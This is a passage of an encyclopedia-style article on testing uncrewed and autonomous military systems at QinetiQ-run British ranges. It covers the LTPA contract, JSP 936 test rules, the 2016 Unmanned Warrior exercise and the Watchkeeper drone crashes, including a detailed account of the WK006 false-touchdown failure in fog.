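# Trials of autonomous systems on the British military ranges run by QinetiQ, including Unmanned Warrior 2016

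## The ranges, the contract and how a trial is arranged

QinetiQ is a British defence company that runs test ranges for the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD). It was formed in 2001, when the MOD split its research agency into QinetiQ and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which stayed in government. A range is an area of land, sea or air that the military closes off for tests and equips with tracking instruments and safety staff. The British ranges were developed to test missiles, shells, torpedoes and crewed aircraft. Several have since been used for uncrewed vehicles. The cases with the fullest public record are the Royal Navy's Unmanned Warrior exercise of 2016, the crashes of the Army's Watchkeeper drone, a 2024 flight in which a crewed jet directed a drone, and a 2026 torpedo firing from an uncrewed submarine.

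An uncrewed vehicle is not necessarily autonomous, since a person may steer it by radio from start to finish. Autonomy is the share of a vehicle's decisions that its own software makes without a person's command. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) sets out its rules on AI in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually cited by its number, JSP 936. JSP 936 defines an automated system as one that performs only pre-programmed actions, and an autonomous system as one that takes a high-level goal from a person and chooses its own course of action from several. A drone that flies a stored list of waypoints is therefore automated.

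### The Long Term Partnering Agreement

QinetiQ runs the ranges under the Long Term Partnering Agreement (LTPA), which the Ministry of Defence (MOD) signed in March 2003 for 25 years, with an option to extend. According to the MOD's official contract notice, *LTPA Extension* (2024), the company manages MOD sites and carries out test and evaluation there. Test and evaluation means measuring a system against stated requirements and judging the results. The MOD still owns the sites.

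In 2019 the MOD committed £1.3 billion for the years to 2028, as part of a deal worth £5.6 billion, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Billion-pound investment in vital MOD testing sites*. In May 2025 the MOD used its option to extend the contract. The new term runs to 2033 and is worth £1.54 billion, according to QinetiQ's *LTPA extension worth £1.54 billion to modernise test & evaluation* (2025). The MOD held no competition for the extension, on the grounds that the contract already included the option and that the work involves classified projects. A separate MOD project is preparing a replacement for the LTPA after March 2033.

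QinetiQ counts 16 sites, while the Ministry of Defence counts 15 on the web page for its test reform programme. The site list in QinetiQ's *Case Studies* also has 15 entries, but one covers both the Hebrides range and the island of St Kilda, which probably explains the difference.

### Five of the sites

Boscombe Down is a military airfield in Wiltshire and the main home of British military flight testing. About 400 of the jobs under the LTPA are there, according to *£1.5 billion contract with QinetiQ for test and evaluation services* by Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S), the MOD's buying arm. The airfield suits uncrewed aircraft in their early stages because the runway, engineers and military test squadrons are in one place. But it is inland and surrounded by towns and villages, so trials that need a lot of empty sky have to go elsewhere. In the 2024 trial, according to QinetiQ, the crewed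 jet took off from Boscombe Down but the drone flew from the Hebrides.

The Aberporth range, on the west coast of Wales, has a sea area covering 6,500 square kilometres of Cardigan Bay with no upper height limit, according to a filing published by the Civil Aviation Authority. Its main work is missile firing, along with infrared and radio jamming. A second block of airspace, set up specifically for drones, lets military drones from the nearby West Wales Airport fly inland to the Army's training area at Sennybridge, about 40 kilometres further east. No other site described here has a similar corridor over populated land.

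The RAF built the Hebrides range in 1957 and 1958 for the Corporal missile. Its facilities are on South Uist, Benbecula and St Kilda, off north-west Scotland. QinetiQ's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the cleared airspace as 115,000 square kilometres, nearly eighteen times the sea area at Aberporth, and says it can be extended to 460,000 for particular trials. Missile and air-defence firings take up most of the programme. The range suits fast drones whose software might do something unexpected, because they can stray a long way before reaching anybody.

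Underwater work takes place at the British Underwater Test and Evaluation Centre (BUTEC), at Kyle of Lochalsh and Applecross on the Scottish mainland opposite Skye. Staff there measure the noise of ships and submarines and test torpedoes, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Highlands and Islands play 'key role' in UK defence*. The Royal Navy's *Unmanned Warrior* (2016) describes a small complex of jetties and boat sheds with an operations room, in sheltered water. The site is convenient for launching and retrieving small uncrewed craft, but conditions are less demanding than in the open Atlantic.

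Shoeburyness, in Essex, has 9,300 acres of land and a further 35,000 of flat tidal sands, which Defence Online describes as good for long-range firing and for recovering the shells. Its staff fire, shake, drop, heat and freeze munitions, and dispose of old ones. QinetiQ's *Our Work at MOD Shoeburyness* mentions no trial of an uncrewed or autonomous system, though some may have taken place there.

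### From request to data

To test a self-routing drone over the sea, a company first submits a request. QinetiQ's *Unmanned air systems test and evaluation* lists one contact at QinetiQ and one at the MOD, and describes the ranges as open to manufacturers, allied forces, and British police and security services. Outside users need the MOD's permission, as noted in *Fully Instrumented Air/Sea Ranges with Core Space Launch Capabilities* (2020) by STFC, a public research body. They also pay commercial rates. For the MOD's own trials, the LTPA already covers the running costs and the range staff.

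Someone then has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk to people is acceptably low. The team behind the drone gathers the evidence, and under JSP 936 the risk owner, the person accountable for the risk, judges whether it is adequate. Dangers specific to AI must go into the same safety case as engine failure or fire, and the analysis must start early in development.

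A drone on the military register must also satisfy the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the MOD's air safety regulator, which regulates only aircraft. Its current guidance is *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). For uncrewed aircraft without full certification, the MAA scales its scrutiny to the aircraft's design and intended use, and to the risk to life for the public and people working around it. A light drone over empty water therefore faces less scrutiny than a heavy one near a village. The MAA expects software that keeps adapting in flight to leave gaps in the safety evidence, and suggests compensating with manual overrides, kill switches or a conventional safety system around the AI.

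The next step is to clear the danger area, the airspace or sea that other traffic must avoid during a trial. For airspace, the MOD proposes the boundaries and the civil regulator approves them, provided the area is no bigger than the task needs. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Aberporth and West Wales Danger Area Airspace Change Decision* (2018) gives an example of how the two negotiate these boundaries. Drone trials out of West Wales Airport used only the southern half of the sea area, but the closure obstructed an airline route into Dublin. The MOD asked to subdivide the area, and the regulator agreed.

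On the day of a trial, QinetiQ's staff close the range. Air traffic controllers at Aberporth warn pilots when the area is active and let them cross when it is safe, according to QinetiQ's *Information for Pilots*. Staff warn boats by VHF radio and, if that fails, send a range safety vessel. Closing the sea is harder because people make a living on it. When the MOD proposed new byelaws for BUTEC, it held working groups with local fishermen, according to its *BUTEC Public Consultation Record* (2016).

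During the flight the range supplies tracking radar and telemetry, the readings that a vehicle radios back. At the Hebrides much of the long-distance tracking comes from St Kilda, where Defence Online reported an upgrade to the radar and telemetry. Range staff use the same data to decide whether the trial is still safe. If it is not, the Hebrides and Aberporth ranges also have equipment for ending a flight on command, known as termination. A radio command cannot reach a drone that has lost its link, so the drone's designers also have to program a lost-link procedure, which makes it climb, circle, fly home or come down in the sea.

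The range provides recovery equipment. Retrieving a vehicle from the seabed avoids the cost of replacing it and may also recover logs stored on board. It is less clear what happens to the data afterwards, as the published LTPA notice contains no requirement for the MOD or QinetiQ to release the results of a trial.

### What JSP 936 demands of testing

JSP 936 applies to trials organisations as well as designers. Its testing rules are based on the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions (sea state, light, traffic and so on) for which it was designed. Testers must cover that domain, including its boundaries and realistic difficult cases, and show that the system stays safe when conditions fall outside it. If developers retrain the software on new data, testers must recheck the old behaviours as well as the new ones, because retraining can make a system lose abilities it had.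 If the trial uses anything other than the final operational system, someone must analyse and address the differences.

Those are all duties. JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice, and its provisions on numbers mostly use "should". Teams should attach a measure of acceptable performance to each requirement and produce evidence that they tested enough, such as figures for how much of the domain they covered. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) expressly declined to provide a scale of dependability, and its cover note calls the rules in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how it will comply. The UK Defence Journal reported that each major MOD organisation now has a senior officer responsible for AI. But a project could follow the compulsory rules and still leave an outsider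 unable to tell how reliable its system is.

Where AI could affect an aircraft's airworthiness, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) wants clear performance targets and proof that they have been met, to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. It also warns that testing every foreseeable condition is infeasible, so good test results cannot replace careful development.

### Demonstration and test

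A demonstration is a run meant to show that something can be done, whereas a test measures how reliably it is done. The word "demonstrate" is ambiguous, though, because JSP 936 uses it to mean "prove with evidence", while a press release about a successful demonstration may describe a single flight.

Suppose a drone must fly home whenever it loses its radio link, and the MOD will accept a failure rate below 5% (an illustrative figure, not an MOD rule). If each run has the same chance *p* of failure, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of exactly 5%, the drone would have a 5.1% chance of completing 58 runs without a failure and a 4.8% chance of completing 59. It therefore takes 59 successes without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

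| Successes in a row, no failures | What they show, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Failure rate below 95% |
| 10 | Failure rate below 26% |
| 59 | Failure rate below 5% |
| 299 | Failure rate below 1% |

A single success, as in the top row, is consistent with a drone that fails nine times out of ten. If one run fails, it takes 93 runs in total to show that the drone meets the target.

It is also optimistic to assume that the flights are independent. Fifty-nine flights in one calm week, with the same software and route, are almost one flight repeated, and none of them will reveal a fault that appears only in heavy rain. Updating the software part-way through creates a separate problem, because the earlier successes were achieved with the old version.

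Demonstrations are still useful. One flight can show that two radios cannot communicate, or that an idea works at all, and it would be foolish to pay for 59 flights before finding that out. Live runs also use up range time, closed airspace and sometimes vehicles. The Ministry of Defence accepts that its present approach, centred on live acceptance tests of real equipment, will increasingly fall short on its own. Its ten-year reform programme, due to finish in 2030, combines live work with digital methods. Simulated runs are cheap enough to do by the thousand, but they support a claim about reliability only as far as the simulator reproduces the things that go wrong at sea.

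### Smaller firms, Droneworks and Swindon

Many new drones come from small companies that have never dealt with a military regulator. The LTPA extension includes an Innovation Gateway meant to bring such firms in. QinetiQ set up Droneworks under the gateway, Barton reported in *QinetiQ launches ‘Droneworks' and plans complex UAS jamming testing* for the defence publisher Janes. Droneworks grew out of an older flight-test partnership between QinetiQ and the MOD. It also involves the RAF's warfare centre and rapid-purchasing office, and 744 Naval Air Squadron, which became the joint test and evaluation squadron for uncrewed aircraft in 2024. The squadron also took over the RAF's trials of drone swarms, according to Janes. In July 2025 its staff were testing a drone at Boscombe Down alongside the manufacturer.

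According to QinetiQ's *DroneWorks*, a small firm gets help with the regulations and access to QinetiQ's engineers and its prototyping and test facilities. The regulatory help may well be the most useful. JSP 936 sets extra requirements for drones designed for civilian use. The MOD must identify how military conditions differ from those the designers had in mind, and the testers must look for drops in performance.

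Such drops are an obvious risk in hostile radio conditions. In July 2026 QinetiQ announced that it had bought a mobile emitter from the Canadian company D-TA Systems for use at LTPA sites. It imitates enemy radars, including early-warning and tracking sets, and can repeat the same signals from one run to the next. The announcement, published by sUAS News as *QinetiQ boosts electronic warfare test and training capability* (2026), is mostly about training fighter and warship crews and includes no uncrewed trial among the planned uses, though repeatable signals would be just as useful for one.

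The MOD has also opened its own test site outside this arrangement. On 12 June 2026 the Defence Secretary, Dan Jarvis, opened the Uncrewed Systems Centre in DroneTEX, a 545,000-square-foot building in Swindon. The Ministry of Defence's *Europe's largest drone testing centre opens in Swindon to boost defence innovation* does not mention QinetiQ or name any outside operator. UK Defence Innovation, the MOD body that funds new technology, is central to the site's dealings with industry, according to Defence Online (2026), and the property developer Panattoni supplied the building. It is unclear how much testing had begun by the opening, since Swindon 24's *New Defence Secretary Dan Jarvis unveils Europe’s largest drone testing centre* (2026) reported that day on what the site "will become". A month later the Royal Navy (2026) described an event there that displayed aerial drones, an uncrewed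 boat and underwater minehunters but did not trial them.

The work planned for Swindon differs from that of the ranges mainly because it is indoors. *MOD indoor uncrewed testing facility confirmed for Swindon* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the centre is to develop and test drones, and to certify them in a way that helps British firms export. The MOD talks of getting new equipment into service in weeks. An indoor flight needs no danger area and does not have to wait for good weather, so a small firm could plausibly fly its 59 runs there in a few days. Those runs would reveal little about the effects of wind, salt water or a hundred-kilometre radio link, and a large aircraft or a torpedo would still have to be tested in Wales or Scotland.

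## Unmanned Warrior 2016

Unmanned Warrior was a Royal Navy exercise in October 2016, in which about 40 companies, research bodies and navies operated more than 50 uncrewed systems off Scotland and Wales. According to Defence Online, Admiral Sir George Zambellas conceived it in 2014 while he was First Sea Lord, the head of the Navy. QinetiQ's *A remarkable showcase for unmanned systems* describes his challenge to industry, scientists and the armed forces to show equipment that could change naval warfare.

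Planning took about 18 months. The organisers attached the event to Joint Warrior, a training exercise that Britain hosts twice a year for NATO and allied forces, to give participants a harder setting, according to Mulligan in *Tomorrow's Defense*. Tepaske (2016), the American team's technical director, wrote in *Unmanned Warrior* that Joint Warrior that autumn brought together more than 30 warships and submarines, 65 aircraft and 5,700 personnel. More than 100 people planned the uncrewed part on a shared online map, according to the Defence Science blog's *Planning a major exercise without paper and powerpoint* (2016).

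The Navy set few requirements. It asked participants what they wanted to show and tried to fit in anything uncrewed that could work at sea. This brought in a wide range of equipment, but also meant there was no common standard to measure it against. The participants paid most of the costs themselves. Commander Peter Pipkin, the Navy's fleet robotics officer, told reporters that the exercise was not a test for any purchase, according to Breaking Defense's *US, UK Do Groundbreaking Drone Exercise Off Scotland* (2016).

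Sources differ on the figure of 50. QinetiQ counts more than 50 vehicles, BAE Systems (2016) counted more than 50 "vehicles, sensors and systems", and Dstl's *MAST goes into action at Unmanned Warrior* mentions just over 40 vehicles.

### Dates, QinetiQ's tasks and the money

Accounts of how long Unmanned Warrior 2016 lasted range from two weeks to six. The Office of Naval Research (2016), which funds science for the US Navy, gave the official dates as 8 to 20 October. The Royal Navy's *Unmanned Warrior media day* (2016) describes a six-week demonstration, and QinetiQ gives the same figure. The longer figure probably includes work before and after the official dates. The National Oceanography Centre (2016) announced on 22 September that the robots for the ocean survey had already started, and an international mine-hunting trial began on 2 October. From 22 September to 20 October is about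 four weeks, and setting up and packing away could account for the other two. QinetiQ also reports five months of follow-on activity.

The MOD's buying arm hired QinetiQ under the LTPA to plan and deliver the event. The company supplied range services and logistics at four sites, managed airspace shared by crewed and uncrewed aircraft, laid and recovered the mines, and hosted the press and 150 invited guests. It also set up a temporary base for anti-submarine work at Stornoway, where the MOD has no facilities. QinetiQ puts the combined cost of everyone's activities and resources at more than £20 million but gives no breakdown.

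Dstl provided a further £4.2 million for a command and control system, which QinetiQ developed with BAE Systems, Thales and the software company SeeByte. QinetiQ ran the ranges, organised the event and led the team that developed its central technology. Its case study also counts good publicity for the LTPA among the successes, so QinetiQ is not a neutral source on how well the event went.

### Surveillance

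Surveillance aircraft were based mainly at Benbecula, on the Hebrides range. According to QinetiQ, uncrewed aircraft flew more than 200 hours of surveillance during the exercise. ScanEagle, a small drone made by Boeing's subsidiary Insitu, flew 55 hours, more than any other type. It carried ViDAR, a camera system whose software detects objects on the surface of the sea. According to Insitu's figures in ASDNews' *ScanEagle Completes Successful Maritime Surface Search* (2016), the drone covered 41,500 square kilometres and, on one flight, located 28 objects in under two hours. ASDNews had reported earlier that month that ViDAR detected jet skis and rubber boats more than 9 kilometres away, naval vessels at 19 kilometres and a freighter beyond 56 kilometres.

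The software only flagged objects. Operators then tracked and identified each one and passed the information to the exercise's control teams. Insitu published detection ranges but not the number of vessels ViDAR missed or of waves it flagged as boats. The weather is also uncertain. Insitu reported sea state six (waves of four to six metres), rain and fog, while *Unmanned, Autonomous Technologies Tested During First Unmanned Warrior Exercise* (Ammon and Dillon, 2016) described the skies over Benbecula as clear and calm so far that month. Conditions may have been worse further out.

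The American team used a ScanEagle to carry a different system, Airborne Computer Vision. According to the Office of Naval Research's *Airborne Computer Vision*, the onboard computer searches each image for vessels and sorts them by size, shape and colour. It then compares each vessel with a library of known vessels and calculates its position. If a vessel meets criteria people set in advance, the computer alerts the fleet.

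Ammon and Dillon, writing for the US Navy, reported that the system "accurately detected and reported more than twice the number of vessels" found on human-only missions. They gave no counts. To judge the result, a reader would need to know how many vessels were present, how many reports were false, and whether both sets of flights covered the same water for the same time. For example, if a crew reported ten vessels and the computer reported 21, the computer would have done far better than the crew if 25 were present, but at least nine of its reports would have been wrong if there were only 12. The team had been in Benbecula for only a few days, so the sample was probably small.

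The Army's Watchkeeper drone took part off west Wales, where the exercise's control ship stopped for two days on its way north, according to *MAPLE at Unmanned Warrior* by Thales, which makes the drone. Watchkeeper flew up to 150 kilometres offshore, worked with a frigate and a merchant ship, and supported simulated landings and naval gunfire. It also tested a new radar mode for picking out moving vessels.

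Dstl brought the Maritime Autonomy Surface Testbed (MAST), a 34-foot boat that could reach 60 miles an hour. Its operators could steer it by remote control or leave the navigation entirely to its software. In a series of mock attacks, MAST tried to get in the way of small, fast boats. It also sent pictures of possible threats back to the fleet. Dstl quoted a naval officer who considered the usefulness of such boats "proven beyond doubt", but did not publish how many attackers MAST stopped.

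### Mine hunting

The mine-hunting teams worked at BUTEC, mostly with torpedo-shaped underwater vehicles that scan the seabed with sonar. The Royal Navy called most of them "truly autonomous in that they are pre-programmed". People set the search pattern, launched the vehicle and left it alone for up to eight hours, which counts as automation under the MOD's later definitions in JSP 936.

The Hell Bay trial, which ran from 2 to 15 October, was the fourth and last in a series by The Technical Cooperation Program, a research partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The teams linked seven underwater vehicles, two surface boats and an aircraft, according to Defence Research and Development Canada's *Exercise UNMANNED WARRIOR* (2016). A submerged vehicle sent its findings to a boat, the boat passed them to the aircraft circling above, and the aircraft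 relayed them to the control centre ashore.

Radio barely works under water, so teams normally have to wait for the vehicle's data before they can send anything back to a suspicious object. A relay lets them start the analysis during the search, as the Office of Naval Research's *MCM C2 using an UAV as a relay platform* explains for a related American design.

*SeeByte Supports Unmanned Warrior Operators* (Marine Technology News, 2016) reports that operators gave this mixed group goals and no-go areas, and the vehicles adapted their paths as conditions changed. This meets the later definition of autonomy. The Canadian lead scientist, Mae Seto, spoke of "world-firsts" in networking the robots. The published accounts give the number of vehicles connected, but not the number of mines found.

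A separate trial compared crewed and uncrewed mine hunting directly, which the MOD described as a first. The design was sound in principle. QinetiQ laid the mines and collected them afterwards, so the organisers would have known where each one was and could have checked every report against its true position. From this they could have worked out the following for each side:

- the detection rate, or the share of the mines laid that each side found
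- the false-alarm rate, or the number of harmless objects reported as mines per square kilometre
- the total time, including the analysis of the sonar data

The MOD published none of these figures. Hawser (2017), in *The March of the Robots?*, wrote that ARCIMS, an uncrewed boat with a towed sensor, had reportedly detected and classified mines faster than a traditional minehunter but had produced more data. A quicker search may not clear the channel any sooner if analysts need an extra day to go through the recordings. Even a perfect score would have meant little unless the minefield was large.

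### Anti-submarine work

Stornoway was the base for the anti-submarine theme. Participants included AutoNaut, a ten-person British company whose wave-propelled boat can collect data at sea for long periods. The American team brought a harbour security system that uses sensors and software to find divers and small underwater vehicles. Tepaske reported that the system had operated successfully but gave no figures.

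The MOD called this the largest coordinated uncrewed anti-submarine event yet held in Britain. There is no public count of submarines detected or missed, possibly because detection ranges would be useful to an adversary.

### Ocean survey

The survey used seven underwater gliders, which travel by changing their buoyancy, and three wave-powered surface craft. The National Oceanography Centre coordinated the mission with the Scottish Association for Marine Science (SAMS), and Dstl was the main sponsor. Dstl wanted data in real time to inform the exercise, according to Hall (2016). The robots measured temperature, salinity, currents and waves, which are useful in anti-submarine work because temperature and salinity affect how sound travels.

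The gliders covered more than 5,000 square kilometres in two weeks and went up to 125 kilometres offshore, into water over 1,000 metres deep, according to Offshore Energy's *UK's Marine Robots Mission Complete*. SAMS's *UK's largest marine robot fleet defies storms to complete successful mission* reports that they did this through a run of Atlantic storms, with gusts of 60 miles an hour and waves of up to seven metres. This is the best public evidence from the exercise that any of the vehicles could cope with rough conditions.

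It was also the most open part of the exercise. The organisers promised to archive all the data at the British Oceanographic Data Centre for other scientists to use, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *UK's largest marine robot fleet defies storms to complete successful mission*.

### One control system for many makers' vehicles

Each uncrewed vehicle normally comes with its own control station and operator. A warship's operations room soon runs out of space for them, and the crew has to look at several screens to understand one situation. The £4.2 million Autonomous Control Exploitation and Realisation (ACER) system was an attempt to solve these problems, and grew out of a longer Dstl research programme called MAPLE. One ACER set was in a container aboard the support ship SD Northern River, which stood in for a warship, and the others were at the Hebrides range and BUTEC.

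The route from order to result had five steps, as set out by Smith and Biggs, in *Securing interoperable and integrated command and control of unmanned systems* (2018), and by a Thales engineer, Chris Skinner, in an interview with Donaldson (2017), in *Team players*:

1. An operator enters the goal, the available vehicles and any no-go areas. A mission planner, which is a piece of software, assigns tasks to groups of vehicles.
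2. A second program, the task planner, turns each group's task into instructions for the individual vehicles.
3. The instructions go to the vehicles, which carry them out and send back video, sonar or radar data.
4. Software converts the data into a common format. For Watchkeeper, Thales wrote a short program that turned the drone's radar data into ship tracks in an open standard. The video already followed commercial standards and needed little work.
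5. The tracks appear on the ship's display beside those from its own radar. The operator can select one and watch any video that goes with it.

The full route worked only for mine hunting. Smith, of Dstl, and Biggs, of QinetiQ, wrote that the team had achieved digital command and control for mine hunting in 2016 and hoped to extend it to surveillance and anti-submarine work in Australia in 2018. Mine hunting is easier because mines stay still. BAE Systems reported that the crew of Northern River tasked the company's fast uncrewed boat from the ship, so some orders were sent in other themes too.

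About half of the vehicles were connected in some way. ACER took in data from 25, according to Army Recognition's *QinetiQ leads next phase of MAPLE unmanned systems exploitation project*. The British hosts had hoped everybody could connect, but the teams could not fix all the faults in time, Tepaske told Breaking Defense. Three countries that used the same software for their underwater vehicles found they had incompatible versions and had to patch them on the spot.

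Skinner told the magazine Unmanned Systems Technology about similar trouble off Wales. Coding errors had put tracks in the wrong place during earlier tests with simulators. Because the drone flew in Wales while the engineers were in Portsmouth, they could not test the complete system until the first day of the trial. There were also too few ships nearby to check the display against, so a range safety boat sailed figures of eight. These are ordinary engineering problems, but they show how little time anyone had left to measure reliability.

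### The MOD's post-event report

The MOD released its report on the exercise after a freedom of information request, and the campaign group Drone Wars UK summarised it in *Unmanned Warrior* (2017). The MOD judged the event highly successful in all five themes, and concluded that uncrewed technology was tougher than people generally thought and could already provide a credible military capability. The highlights included a survey of more than 5,000 square kilometres of ocean, which matches the figure for the gliders.

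The report also lists two small drones ditching in the sea, minor lithium battery fires, and one drone failing to follow its lost-link procedure correctly. Surveillance flights alone totalled 200 hours, so there was at most about one ditching per hundred flying hours, though nobody has published the total for all flights.

The lost-link fault is the most serious of the three for autonomy, because the operator could not step in to correct it. Drone Wars UK does not say what the drone did instead, how close it came to people or whether the designers found the cause. The MOD recorded more findings in two other documents, on lessons and on how to use them, but had not released either when Drone Wars UK wrote.

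According to the report, uncrewed vehicles were unlikely to reduce the number of people needed in the short term, and the Navy would have to retrain its sailors to monitor vehicles and process data. Smith and Biggs likewise wrote in 2018 that running a group of such vehicles would take several operators for each one. But in later experiments, which they reported in 2019, a team of four managed more than 20 vehicles, although some of those were only in transit and needed little attention. The operators did no better with a high level of autonomy than with a more modest one, and they preferred to keep control of how much the software decided. ACER remained a research tool and lacked the resilience that a warship would need.

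### Late, unambitious and a sales pitch?

Peter Roberts of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, told the Guardian that the exercise was "late to the game and not very ambitious", according to Drone Wars UK. He compared it with American trials in the Caribbean, where manufacturers had to prove their equipment in real operations against drug smugglers. He also called the British exercise a sales pitch for British business. Tim Robinson, editor of the magazine Aerospace, asked why the RAF's Reaper drone was missing, and argued that the larger cost would be the networks that share data between ships, aircraft and ground stations.

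The organisers would have accepted much of the point about sales. Pipkin told a conference in January 2016 that the event was "not 'a bidding process'" but a chance to promote British innovation and industry and to reshape the market, according to the Royal Navy's *Demonstrating UK innovation at Unmanned Warrior* (2016). QinetiQ describes the primary goal as raising the profile of uncrewed systems among the invited guests, and the exercise did well by that standard, with guests from 18 countries.

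The charge of low ambition is only partly fair. Linking ten vehicles from three countries was difficult, and the gliders worked through storms. But a trial is much easier when a company chooses its own task and agrees the time and place in advance than when it has to find smugglers who are hiding. Robinson's point about networks is well supported, since many of the recorded problems were in the connections between systems.

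### Minehunters and REPMUS

Mine hunting was the theme that led most clearly to equipment in use. In September 2017 Admiral Sir Philip Jones, by then First Sea Lord, announced that the Navy intended to have an uncrewed capability for routine mine work in British waters within two years, Hawser reported. In 2018 the Navy tested an uncrewed minesweeper at BUTEC after £13 million of investment, according to the Royal Navy's *Minesweeping returns as RN trials new autonomous boat* (2018).

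Progress after that was slower than Jones's timetable suggested. The Royal Navy (2024) reported that by March 2024 an uncrewed minehunter called Harrier was operating in the Gulf, where its crew ashore and afloat were still gathering lessons before the main delivery of equipment. That July the Navy announced that another boat, Apollo, had handled most of its tasks independently under certain conditions in Weymouth Bay, while operators watched its data throughout. Such boats keep sailors out of the minefield, but they still need people to supervise them, as the MOD had predicted in 2016.

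Dstl took the control system to Australia in 2018 for Autonomous Warrior, which the hosts planned as a continuation of the British event. The system controlled a successor to MAST there. In September 2019 it went to REPMUS, a yearly exercise in Portugal that has become the main recurring event of this kind. Janes (2019) reported that the priority there was to connect as many different vehicles as possible, whether or not they were militarily useful.

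At REPMUS in 2023 the British, American and Dutch navies ran a joint underwater mine search using SeeByte's Neptune software, which had also linked the vehicles at BUTEC. During the search, the vehicles recognised possible mines and went back for a closer look. HII (2024), the American company that makes the vehicles, says this was the first time operational units from several countries had carried out such a mission together.

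## The Watchkeeper crashes at Boscombe Down and Aberporth

Watchkeeper was a surveillance drone that the British Army flew from 2014 until its retirement in 2025. Thales won the contract in 2005, and the Israeli company Elbit designed the aircraft. The two firms jointly owned UAV Tactical Systems (U-TacS), which built Watchkeepers in Britain and supplied civilian crews. The drone had a wingspan of nearly 11 metres, weighed up to 500 kilograms and carried cameras and a radar. The Army had expected it to be fully in service by 2013, but delays, partly in certifying the software, pushed clearance for military flying back to February 2014, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *Watchkeeper 006* (2016). The authority, part of the MOD, orders investigations into military accidents.

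The crew worked in a container on the ground. An onboard flight computer, rather than the pilot, directly controlled the drone's tail, flaps and throttle from take-off to landing, following a stored plan and accepting new commands by radio. It used fixed rules written by engineers, with no machine learning. Watchkeeper was therefore automated under the later definitions in JSP 936, although *Watchkeeper 006* calls it "semi-autonomous".

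### Five crashes in under four years

Five Watchkeepers crashed at or near the two sites between October 2014 and June 2018. The table gives the cause for the first three but only the circumstances for WK043 and WK050.

| Aircraft | Date and place | Purpose | Crew | Cause or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WK031 | 16 October 2014, West Wales Airport | Training | U-TacS civilians | Computer registered a landing 10 to 15 feet too early and pitched the nose down |
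| WK006 | 2 November 2015, Boscombe Down | Training | Army | Computer registered a landing at 325 feet and later pitched the nose down |
| WK042 | 3 February 2017, Cardigan Bay | Test of de-icing equipment | Thales | Moisture in an airspeed sensor, then a stall |
| WK043 | 24 March 2017, Cardigan Bay | Training | Army, U-TacS and Thales | Fell into the sea |
| WK050 | 13 June 2018, near West Wales Airport | Army flight | 47th Regiment Royal Artillery | Came down in trees while climbing |

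FlightGlobal and Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* reported the details of the WK031 crash. WK043 was being used to train Army students converting to the aircraft, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 200763*. The network's entry for WK050, *Wikibase Occurrence # 212135*, relies on news reports and other unofficial sources.

Only WK042 was on an equipment trial. But testing and training were not sharply separated at West Wales, where all Watchkeeper flights took place under military flight test permits.

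West Wales Airport is privately owned and separate from MOD Aberporth, the nearby range that QinetiQ runs. The airport says it has provided services and accommodation for Watchkeeper testing since 2009. Thales ran the flying there, and QinetiQ flew none of the five aircraft. When WK042 crashed in the range's danger area, Aberporth's controllers gave the crew the aircraft's last known position, and salvage teams used the range's radar data to decide where to search. QinetiQ flight test engineers and data analysts also helped investigate the crash, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019). QinetiQ also manages Boscombe Down, where WK006 crashed. The report on that crash lists the company among those that assisted the investigators but doesn't specify how.

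### How WK006 registered a landing at 325 feet

WK006 took off from Boscombe Down in fog, with visibility of 150 metres, to give two newly qualified operators more practice. The captain saw the weather as a chance to show them what the radar could do through cloud. The fog was still there when the aircraft returned more than four hours later.

The flight computer had to register touchdown before it could start its post-landing actions, such as pressing the nose wheel on to the runway for steering. An early prototype had a mechanical switch on the main wheels for this. Thales removed it because such switches had sometimes failed on an older drone, the Hermes 450, and because the Army wanted to use rough landing strips that might damage one. Software made two checks instead:

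1. **Height.** After the drone passed the "connect point", where the landing approach begins, a laser altimeter reading below one metre opened a short time window for detecting touchdown.
2. **Movement.** During that window, the computer took a measure of vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared, and subtracted the pitch rate, in degrees per second. If the result stayed above 7 for a tenth of a second, the computer registered a touchdown.

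In a normal landing the wheels jolt the aircraft upwards while the nose drops. A dropping nose has a negative pitch rate, so subtracting it from the acceleration measure increases the result. But the nose can also drop quickly in flight. WK006 was above its landing path at the connect point and pitched down at up to 12 degrees per second to reach it. Even if the acceleration measure had been −4 (an illustrative figure), the result would have been −4 − (−12) = 8, enough to count as a touchdown.

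The height check should have ruled this out. But the laser beams reflected off cloud just below the drone, and both altimeters read less than a metre. The software did not compare those readings with the GPS or barometric height at that stage. The flight computer's records show what happened on the final approach:

| Seconds before impact | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 62.0 | 362 feet | Lasers read 0.34 and 0.94 metres, and the touchdown window opens |
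| 60.8 | About 350 feet | Computer registers a touchdown, then a bounce |
| 59.2 | About 330 feet | Window times out, but an override blocks the automatic abort |
| 58.5 | 325 feet | Computer sets its status to "on ground" |
| 22.5 | 136 feet | Computer rejects both laser readings but keeps the "on ground" status |
| 1.7 | 23 feet | Landing flare begins, and the computer moves straight to its post-landing actions |
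| 0 | Runway | Drone hits the ground 35 degrees nose down |

The two middle heights are estimates from the readings on either side. The final command would have been correct for an aircraft already rolling along the runway.

### What the crew saw and could do

The drone had already aborted two approaches that afternoon. Each time, fog had caused the touchdown window to open too early, and on the second approach the computer had also registered a false touchdown. Both times, a safeguard made the drone abandon the landing and climb away because it had not reached the rolling stage within 2.8 seconds of the laser readings.

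Before the third approach the crew selected Master Override, which blocks every automatic abort. They could still have aborted manually at any point in the last minute. Their screens had shown "Land Status Timeout" on all three approaches, and "Air Jump" briefly on the second and third. "Air Jump" meant that the computer had registered a touchdown followed by a bounce, which was impossible at over 300 feet. The manuals explained little about the landing phase, so the crew lacked the information to interpret the message.

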